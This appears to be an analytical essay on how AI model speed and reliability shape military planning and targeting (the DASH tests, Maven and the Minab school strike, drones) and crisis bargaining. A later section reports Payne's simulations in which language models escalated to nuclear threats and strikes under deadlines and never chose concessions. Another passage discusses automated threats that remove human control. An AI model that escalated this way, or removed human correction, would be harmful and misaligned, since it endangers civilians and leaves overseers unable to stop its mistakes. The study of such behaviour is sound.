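The Air Force Test Center's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the figures for DASH 3, which took place in September. The 97 per cent applies only to the best systems, while the 48 per cent describes typical human performance, so the gap between an average machine and an average team was probably smaller. The officer in charge also reported no hallucinations (invented facts) in DASH 3. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning programs made subtle errors. News reports differ on whether AI plans fail or are nearly always sound, partly because they describe different tests.

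The speed claims also need careful reading. A widely quoted factor of 400 in DASH 2 compares the time per plan, which was 320 seconds for people and 0.8 seconds for machines, but a commander waiting for a set of plans would get it 120 times sooner. The Air Force describes the machines in DASH 3 as up to 90 per cent faster, but a drop from 19 minutes to less than one is a reduction of about 95 per cent.

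Someone still has to check the plans. If a share s of them is usable, a checker who takes them one by one must review 1 ÷ s of them on average to find a usable one. If each check takes five minutes, a program that plans in eight seconds with 70 per cent usable plans produces an approved plan in 7.3 minutes on average. One that takes a full minute but has 97 per cent usable plans needs only 6.2 minutes, and a human staff with 48 per cent needs about 29. A weaker model that spends a little longer on each plan and makes fewer errors can therefore produce an approved plan sooner than a quicker one.

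Producing more plans does not help if nobody can check them. In DASH 2, two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, about 90 of those 300 would be bad. A bad plan can look convincing, for example if it assigns a heat-seeking weapon to a target under thick cloud. If the checker misses one bad plan in five, nearly 8 per cent of the approved plans will be bad when 70 per cent of the generated plans are valid, but only 0.6 per cent when 97 per cent are valid.

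### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used AI-assisted targeting on a large scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, radar data and intelligence reports. It helped officers identify priority targets and choose weapons, as Klare (2026) describes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, one every 86 seconds on average, and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Maven supported almost all the strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

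Maven includes Anthropic's Claude, which scans and summarises documents, according to Albergotti. Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

On the first morning of the attack on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in the south of the country. A provincial governor put the time at 10.45, an hour after the attack began, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

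Press accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. American databases still listed the site as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. But walls and separate entrances seem to have cut the school off from the base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found an analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019. The analyst's remarks were in a system not connected to the main targeting database, and never reached the people who planned the strike. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

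Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on Maven. Some expected it to point out old records and contradictions, though it is unclear why. After staff entered the site along with other candidates, Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and the pace of the attack left less time for further confirmation. Cohen's sources describe a more deliberate choice, in which senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date.

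A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti's sources blame analysts, who they believe put the site on a target list long before the war and failed to notice the changes in later images. In March, officials conducting the preliminary inquiry also thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. These accounts don't necessarily conflict with Bloomberg's, since people may have made the original mistake years earlier and others may have trusted the software to catch it.

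The official findings might settle how much each failure contributed, but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to O'Connor. An officer from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, according to Cohen. On 19 May, Central Command's chief said the investigation was nearly over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In a July letter (2026), Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon when it would publish the report and why the school had stayed on the list for years, and set a deadline of 14 August. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the findings back until after the elections on 3 November.

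In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack and had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Whatever the inquiry finds, the case shows how a military can select targets faster than its staff can check them. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Torpey. If one person had to review 1,000 targets in the 48 hours before an attack, working without sleep, they would have less than three minutes per target. Ten people sharing the work would have about 29 minutes per target. No member of any civilian harm team reviewed the site in Minab before the missiles were launched.

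A slow model with plenty of computing power is well suited to checking a fixed list of targets, because each target can have its own instance. At 19 minutes per target, the weaker model in the worked example would need 13 days to check 1,000 targets one after another, but a hundred instances would finish in just over three hours. The model would need access to the right records, such as recent images and the analyst's remarks. After the strike, Palantir added functions that review the underlying intelligence again and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies.

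Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and State Department on civilian harm, warns that AI can speed up mistakes if it merely copies existing military tasks. He told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the third stage of damage assessment for Minab, in which analysts study all the relevant images and intelligence. One official said the internal investigation was meant to replace it. But Central Command restricted access to the investigation's findings, so commanders who were still ordering strikes could not easily use them.

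The wider war also gives reason to doubt that a faster cycle is enough to win. Cooper maintains that the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days. Yet by July, Cooper had reportedly told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and ships. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that strategic air power failed again despite help from AI. More computing power can help find the next target sooner, but it may not show whether destroying that target will end the war.

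### Aircraft that decide many times a second

Language models are too slow for the close air combat that Boyd studied. A fighter flying at 250 metres per second covers 5 metres while GPT-6 Astra produces one token at standard speed, and 20 kilometres in the 80 seconds the stronger model needs to answer. Autonomous combat aircraft therefore use policies, small neural networks that turn measurements such as speed, height and the opponent's position directly into control movements many times a second.

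DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested such policies in a simulator in August 2020, in a contest called AlphaDogfight. Eight teams entered programs, and the winner, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none. The conditions favoured the program because it knew the exact position of the pilot's aircraft, both sides could use only guns, and mistakes in the simulator had no physical consequences.

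Real flights followed on the X-62A, a modified F-16 whose computers can take over the controls. From December 2022 to September 2023, test teams flew it 21 times with AI policies and changed more than 100,000 lines of its software. In the final month, it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The safety pilots on board never had to take over during these fights. The Air Force did not say who won, so the flights are better evidence that a policy can control a real fighter safely than that it can beat a good pilot.

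Nearly all the computation in these systems takes place before the fight, when the policy trains against simulated opponents. Heron's program trained on billions of simulated engagements. A country with second-rate methods but plenty of chips can run more of this training, and a policy that takes 14 times as much training reacts no more slowly in the air. However, the training depends on the simulator's accuracy, and an opponent may use manoeuvres or weapons that the simulator did not include. The extensive changes to the X-62A's software suggest that a policy that succeeds in a simulator still needs much work before it can fly safely.

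### Drones that cannot reach a data centre

A small drone usually depends on a radio link to its operator, which an enemy can jam by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. If the drone's decisions come from a large model in a data centre, jamming cuts it off from that model too. Making the model faster or running more attempts in parallel won't help, because the answer can't reach the drone.

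In Ukraine, where jamming is common near the front, both armies use drones that can finish an attack without a link to the operator. The operator picks a target from the camera image, and a small vision model on board keeps the drone heading towards it for the last few hundred metres. This model is far less capable than the best ones in data centres, but Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

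Whether the better model or the nearer one is more useful depends on how often the link works. Leaving delay aside, the distant model is the better choice only if

chance that the link works > success rate of the model on board ÷ success rate of the distant model

If the distant model makes the right choice 95 per cent of the time and the one on board 75 per cent, the link has to work at least 79 per cent of the time for the distant model to do as well as the one on board. Delay raises this threshold. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers its last 300 metres in ten seconds, so an answer that takes 80 seconds is useless at that stage even over a perfect link.

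A drone can also use a distant model to plan the route and suggest targets while the link works, and a model on board to take over when the link fails, much like the planner and reactor in AgileThinker. Both armies in Ukraine avoid radio jamming by connecting some drones to their operators with a thin optical fibre that unwinds in flight. It makes the drone heavier and limits its range, but the operator can keep consulting larger models as long as the fibre stays intact.

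A drone's weight and power supply also limit inference scaling. A party with a huge data centre can't use its spare chips to help a drone it can't communicate with, and running 16 attempts at once on board takes memory and battery power that the drone may not have. This hurts a side that relies on computing power to make up for a weaker model, but it also keeps the other side from using its best model. Both sides then have to use small models, and the country that leads in large models does not necessarily lead in small ones. Distillation can improve a small model in advance, and small models with downloadable weights are available to almost anyone.

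### Which decisions can wait

Contests between individual weapons are often races, because the first tank or aircraft to fire accurately may destroy its opponent before it can fire back. Missile defence has to meet a short deadline instead. A ship's radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second the missile arrives in about 90 seconds, so the stronger model's 80 seconds of reasoning would leave almost no time for an interceptor to reach it. Fixed programs and small trained networks handle both cases, and people can only decide in advance when to switch them on. Leaders have a little longer to respond to warning of a nuclear attack, but a mistake could do far more harm.

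The situation changes during attacks on moving targets and most manoeuvres by larger units. A lorry travelling at 36 kilometres an hour moves 800 metres while the stronger model reasons and 11 kilometres while the weaker one does. Better tracking can make up for slow reasoning, because a plan loses much less of its value if another sensor keeps following the lorry and supplies its latest position. The situation changes more slowly when an infantry brigade needs six hours to reach a new position, and delays in passing on orders may mask the 17-minute difference between the two models.

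Planning an operation is usually a deadline contest, and the attacker often sets the deadline. A commander who can choose the day of an attack can wait until a slow model has finished and people have checked its output. The defender doesn't know the date, so it may have to be ready much earlier. Once the attack begins, this advantage shrinks, because both sides have to revise their plans as the situation changes.

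Most logistics decisions can take hours or days, and they have good verifiers. A program can check whether every unit in a supply plan gets enough fuel, whether two convoys need the same bridge at once, and whether the lorries can carry the load. A weaker model can therefore produce many plans in parallel and discard those that fail. The verifier can't predict whether the enemy will destroy the bridge, so the best plan on paper may still need spare routes and stocks.

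Intelligence analysts may have months to study buildings, factories and supply networks, but their conclusions are harder to check, and they may never learn whether they were right. An enemy may also try to mislead them by putting up dummy aircraft or hiding weapons in ordinary warehouses, and many instances of the same model may all fall for the same deception. A weaker model has enough time for this work, and extra computation helps it read more reports and compare more images, but a new photograph or a report from someone on the ground may help more than another week of reasoning.

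## Crisis bargaining between states

In a crisis, one state demands that another withdraw its troops, remove its missiles or give up a territory, and threatens force if it refuses. Both governments would usually prefer a settlement to a war, but each wants the terms to favor it. A model can draft replies, estimate what the opponent will accept or check whether a reported attack is real. A government whose model is slow at these tasks might have to accept worse terms.

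### What the two sides divide

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some settlement should always be better for both. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) builds on this point. Suppose a disputed territory is worth 100 to each of two states, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Each can then expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Both therefore prefer any division that gives each side between 40 and 60 to war, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. A side that replies faster still can't push the other below 40, because the other would rather fight.

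Fearon asks why states still go to war when such divisions exist. One reason is private information. Leaders know more about their own army and resolve than their opponents do, and can gain by exaggerating both. Before the war of 1904, Japan repeatedly offered Russia a compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Russian leaders refused because they were almost certain they would win and thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, since the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about its army, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. The two governments exchanged proposals for months, so quicker replies would not have solved the problem.

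Another reason is that one side may profit from breaking an agreement. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. States are in the same position when the side that attacks first is more likely to win. In the example, suppose each state wins 65 per cent of the time if it strikes first. Each can then expect 65 − 10 = 55 from a surprise attack, and no division of 100 gives both sides 55. In general, no peaceful division is safe if

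chance of winning by striking first − chance of winning after being struck > the two sides' combined costs of war, as a share of the prize

A smaller advantage narrows the range without closing it. At 57 per cent, each side needs at least 47, which leaves a range from 47 to 53. Faster planning could narrow the range if it lets one side strike before the other can disperse its aircraft or move its missiles.

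Fearon doubts that fear of a first strike often causes war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, this advantage became a concern only late in the crisis, and striking first also had political drawbacks. The advantage probably made other problems harder to solve by narrowing the range of settlements both sides would accept, which left little room for bluffing and error. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in war depends partly on chance.

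The same lack of trust can matter over years. A declining state may attack because its rising rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its greater strength later. Fearon considers this motive more common than fear of a first strike. A temporary lead in AI might create such a motive, but response times measured in minutes wouldn't affect it.

### Ultimatums, mobilisation and missile warnings

The time available to a government varies enormously with the source of the pressure.

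| Source of pressure | Example | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation | An army assembling near a border | Days or weeks |
| Ultimatum | Austria-Hungary to Serbia, 23 July 1914 | 48 hours |
| Ultimatum | Germany to Russia, 31 July 1914 | 12 hours |
| Missile warning | A missile from another continent | About 30 minutes of flight, with perhaps 10 left for a decision |
| Missile warning | A missile from a submarine near the coast | 10 to 15 minutes of flight, with very little left for a decision |

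The weaker model in the worked example needs 19 minutes, so it could finish many times before either ultimatum expired. After a missile warning, a leader who wants to launch before the enemy's missiles land is in a deadline contest, and only the stronger model, which needs 80 seconds, could finish in time.

Even with more reasoning, a leader may be unable to tell whether a warning of attack is real. Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year. About 99 in 100 alarms are then false. But if leaders in a crisis put the chance of an attack that month at 10 per cent, the same alarm would be more than 90 per cent likely to be real. The system is equally reliable in both cases, so the conclusion depends mostly on how likely the leaders already thought an attack was.

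That fear can grow as each side considers what the other fears. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this "multiplier" effect increases a small initial chance of attack. An armed householder who meets an armed burglar may shoot only because the burglar might shoot first, and the burglar may reason the same way. Robert Powell later argued that no such spiral occurs between fully rational opponents. Fearon adds that if each side wants to attack only when it expects the other to, they should be able to solve the problem by talking. However, a missile warning may leave too little time to talk.

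In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. His judgment required general knowledge and a willingness to distrust the system. A model might reach the same conclusion in seconds, but one that treated the satellite report as reliable could spend 19 minutes refining a retaliation plan.

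### What a quicker reply is worth

Even if both sides have time to negotiate, the quicker one might get better terms. Ariel Rubinstein published the standard model of such bargaining in 1982. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains it and several variations. In the model, two players divide a prize that loses value over time. One makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer after a delay. They take turns until they agree.

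Suppose the quick side needs time d1 to make a counter-offer, the slow side needs time d2, and the prize loses value at rate r for both. Let x be the quick side's share when it makes the offer, and y the slow side's share when the slow side makes it. If the slow side refuses, it can get y, but only after a delay of d2. The quick side therefore has to offer it exactly the present value of that:

1 − x = e^(−r × d2) × y

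When the slow side makes the offer, the same reasoning gives

1 − y = e^(−r × d1) × x

Solving the two equations gives the quick side's share when it opens the bargaining:

x = (1 − e^(−r × d2)) ÷ (1 − e^(−r × (d1 + d2)))

When the delays are short compared with the time in which the prize loses much of its value, this is close to

x = d2 ÷ (d1 + d2)

With delays of 1 and 9 minutes, the quick side gets about 90 per cent of the prize, and almost as much if the slow side makes the first offer. In the worked example, with delays of 80 seconds and 19 minutes, it gets 93 per cent. Neither delay occurs, because rational players agree on the first offer. With delays of 1 and 9 minutes, the slow side accepts a poor offer because it would lose nine minutes' worth of the prize by refusing, whereas the quick side would lose only one minute's worth.

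### Changing the assumptions

The 90 per cent applies to the whole prize only if a failure to agree leaves both sides with nothing. In Fearon's example, the slow side can expect 40 from war. Binmore and colleagues show that a player whose alternative is worth more than its bargaining share gets the value of that alternative, and the other player gets the rest, so the quick side would get 60. If war may instead break out by accident during negotiations, the two sides divide only the 20 that peace saves. The quick side then gets 40 plus 90 per cent of 20, or 58. In both cases, answering nine times as fast gets the quick side 8 to 10 points more than an even split would.

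The formula also assumes that both sides lose value at the same rate. If the rates differ, the quick side's share is close to

r2 × d2 ÷ (r1 × d1 + r2 × d2)

A side that responds nine times as fast as its opponent but is also nine times as impatient gets only half of what they are bargaining over. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2021) randomly assigned people different waiting times for their payment and found that patience increased bargaining power. The bargaining took almost no time, so the experiment did not test response speed. States can acquire patience in advance. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) gives the example of a union that builds up a strike fund before wage talks. A country could similarly stockpile fuel and food.

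Responding faster helps a side only if the loss from delay is large enough to notice. If a crisis reduces the prize's value to each side by 1 per cent per day, a nine-minute delay reduces it by about 0.006 per cent. In theory the quicker side still gets 90 per cent of the prize. But Binmore and colleagues point out that if players can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and waiting for the next offer costs less than one cent, any division can be an equilibrium. They think people usually perceive differences in a settlement more finely than differences in losses from delay, but that seems doubtful for a few minutes of a diplomatic crisis. Response speed has more effect once fighting has begun. If the prize loses half its value every hour, a nine-minute delay reduces it by about 10 per cent.

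The quick side's advantage also depends on how the losses arise. If each side loses a fixed amount per minute instead of a percentage of the prize, the quick side gets the whole prize in Rubinstein's model if it makes the first offer. If the danger comes from each refusal, for example because every refusal has the same chance of ending the talks, both sides face the same risk and the split is nearly equal. Speed is therefore an advantage when two navies are shadowing each other, because they run a risk every minute, but not when the danger is that a mediator may walk out after the next refusal.

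A side can benefit from being slow to judge offers. The basic bargaining model lets each side accept or refuse an offer at once, but a real government first has to judge it. Suppose the slow side takes eight minutes to judge an offer and one minute to write a counter-offer, while the quick side judges instantly and also writes in one minute. If the slow side refuses, the quick side can accept the counter-offer one minute later. If the quick side refuses, it has to wait nine minutes, one to write its own offer and eight for the slow side to judge it. This reverses the shares, giving the slow side about 90 per cent. An AI model that needs longer to reason therefore doesn't necessarily weaken its government's position, because the effect depends on whether the extra time comes before or after the decision to refuse.

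When a deadline is fixed and refusing the last offer leaves both sides with nothing, the side that makes that offer can demand almost everything. A side that replies in one minute can wait until eight minutes remain, then make an offer that its slower opponent has no time to counter. The slow side can protect itself by preparing an offer early and sending it in the last 30 seconds. In theory, both sides foresee how the bargaining will end and settle immediately, but real negotiators often settle just before a deadline. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) suggests that an organisation whose members have trouble communicating may lose track of the time.

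Private information can make a quick answer harmful. In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (Admati and Perry, 1987), players choose how long to wait between offers, and a strong player may wait to prove its strength. The delay remains even when the minimum time between offers becomes very small, so faster models would not remove it. A government that accepts or improves an offer within 80 seconds may appear desperate, so it might do better to have its answer ready but hold it until the next day.

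### Leaving the last chance to the other side

Rubinstein's model lets a player abandon any earlier position. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) treated bargaining largely as a struggle to make such a retreat impossible, or at least damaging. A government that has promised its voters not to give up an island can tell the other side that it has no room to compromise. Muthoo describes this as a weakness that becomes a strength, because it is harder to get concessions from the side that would suffer more from breaking its promise.

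The ability to commit can reverse the slight advantage that Rubinstein's model gives to whoever makes the first offer. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015), both players can visibly commit to a share before each round. If committing reduces a player's payoff only slightly, but by more for larger shares, the players swap the shares they would get in Rubinstein's model, so the responder gets the larger one.

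Slow decision-making can commit a state to an action because the state cannot reverse it in time. Suppose a state sends a convoy towards a port that its opponent has blockaded. The convoy will arrive in one hour, but the state needs two hours to reconsider and recall it. The opponent can lift the blockade within minutes, so it is the only side that can still prevent a collision. Schelling calls this the "last clear chance", a term from accident law. If the opponent fears a collision more than it values the blockade, it gives way because it is the side that can react in time.

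A side can gain the same advantage by making itself unreachable. Muthoo (1999), in *Procedures*, notes that a player may close the channel of communication for a while, even though this can hurt both sides. This works only if the opponent knows, before committing itself, that the ships can't turn back. If the message announcing the convoy arrives late, or the opponent thinks the two-hour delay is a bluff, neither side gives way. Both sides may also commit themselves at the same moment, leaving neither with the last chance to avoid a clash.

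The quicker side can respond by giving up some control, for example by handing the blockade to an automatic system that fires on any ship crossing a line and that no one can switch off in time. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites research by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A side that uses a fast model this way gains both speed and commitment but loses the ability to correct a mistake.

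### Leaders, allies and messages

Most diplomatic exchanges are much slower than a model. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. According to Payne, his advisers' recorded meetings lasted 43 hours in total. When the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a settlement on 26 October, the message took about 12 hours to reach Washington in full. A second message with tougher terms arrived before the Americans had replied. The 17-minute difference between the two models would have been about 2 per cent of the time the first message took.

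The table adds human time to each side's reply in the worked example. It uses Rubinstein's model and assumes that people spend this time preparing and approving a counter-offer.

| Human time per reply, on each side | Side with the stronger model | Side with the weaker model | Stronger side's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 min 20 s | 18 min 40 s | 93% |
| 1 hour | 1 h 1 min | 1 h 19 min | 56% |
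| 6 hours | 6 h 1 min | 6 h 19 min | 51% |
| 1 day | 24 h 1 min | 24 h 19 min | 50% |

If both sides need six hours, and the side with the stronger model then needs another hour to consult its allies, that side's share falls to 47 per cent. It might gain more from a standing agreement with its allies than from a faster model.

However, leaders do not control every decision at this pace. Governments delegate some decisions, such as those in air defence, to officers or machines, and the results can change the crisis that leaders are trying to negotiate. On 27 October 1962, for example, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft without waiting for Moscow's approval. If two automatic systems took turns to escalate, at 80 seconds per step, they could complete ten steps in just over 13 minutes, while leaders might still be reading the report of the first.

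### Crises played by language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study by Rivera and colleagues, tested several of that period's language models in simplified conflicts. According to Payne, it found that the models tended to escalate. Payne also cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

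Payne had three models lead two fictional nuclear powers through 21 longer games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. The scenario set a deadline in 12 games. The other nine had no deadline but ended after at most 40 turns. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

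| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most under a deadline. Without one, it was usually restrained, and its opponents took advantage of its restraint. When there was a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on Payne's scale, where 1,000 is full nuclear war. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

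Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline. Three reached full nuclear war. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two GPT-5.2 had picked a lower step that the simulation's random accidents raised to the maximum. No model selected any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

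The evidence for a deadline effect is suggestive but limited. If GPT-5.2's six wins had been distributed at random among its 12 games, there would have been about a 3 per cent chance that all six were deadline games. But the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of these differences from those of the deadlines. Developers have since replaced all three models. The rules may also have encouraged escalation, since the side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory.

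Payne counted these deadlines in turns, and the game waited for both models before moving on, so latency carried no penalty. The results show that telling a model about a deadline may change what it recommends, even when it has plenty of time to think. A faster service would not protect a government from that effect.

### Ways to gain time

A leader who is sure they can retaliate later doesn't have to decide within ten minutes of a warning. Missiles on submarines provide this assurance because an attacker can't easily find and destroy them all. They remove the deadline for both models in the worked example, but a leader may still hurry to strike the enemy's remaining missiles before they are launched, or because they doubt that orders will reach the submarines after an attack.

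Hotlines deliver messages faster, which leaves more time for thought. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in 1963, after communication delays during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried text instead of speech, which made misunderstandings less likely and gave each side time to consider its reply. A hotline doesn't help if one side refuses to answer, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A faster channel also carries bluffs faster, so it does not solve Fearon's problem of private information.

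Governments could also agree to store warheads away from their missiles or to pause, for example for a day, between a warning and any further military step. If every reply must take at least a day, the delays in Rubinstein's formula become equal and the faster side loses its advantage, as a fast trading firm would in an hourly auction. This makes agreement harder, because the side with the faster model has to give up that advantage, but it may still accept if it fears an accidental war more than it values better terms. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (2005, first published in 1960) argued that cooperating with potential enemies against surprise attack can improve a country's own military position, so a government can support such measures without renouncing its military policy.

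Pauses have two further weaknesses. A state that has just seized a town can use the day to fortify it, so a pause tends to favour whoever moved last before it began. The side that secretly breaks the pause may also gain the advantage of striking first, as one of Fearon's gunslingers would. It is much harder for inspectors to check that software will wait for 24 hours than to check that warheads are in a storehouse, because the software's owner could change it in minutes.

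In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement rules out the most dangerous form of delegation, though neither side can verify which systems the other has installed. A person who has ten minutes and a confident recommendation from a model may do little more than approve it. The statement does not cover conventional attacks or cyber operations, which could create the crisis in which a leader must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

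Some strategists see a case for automating retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to make a counter-attack possible even if its leaders were dead. One argument for the system was that leaders who trusted it would have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so it could give people more time. The objection is that a false signal or a software fault might start the war the system was meant to deter, with nobody in Petrov's position to doubt the report.
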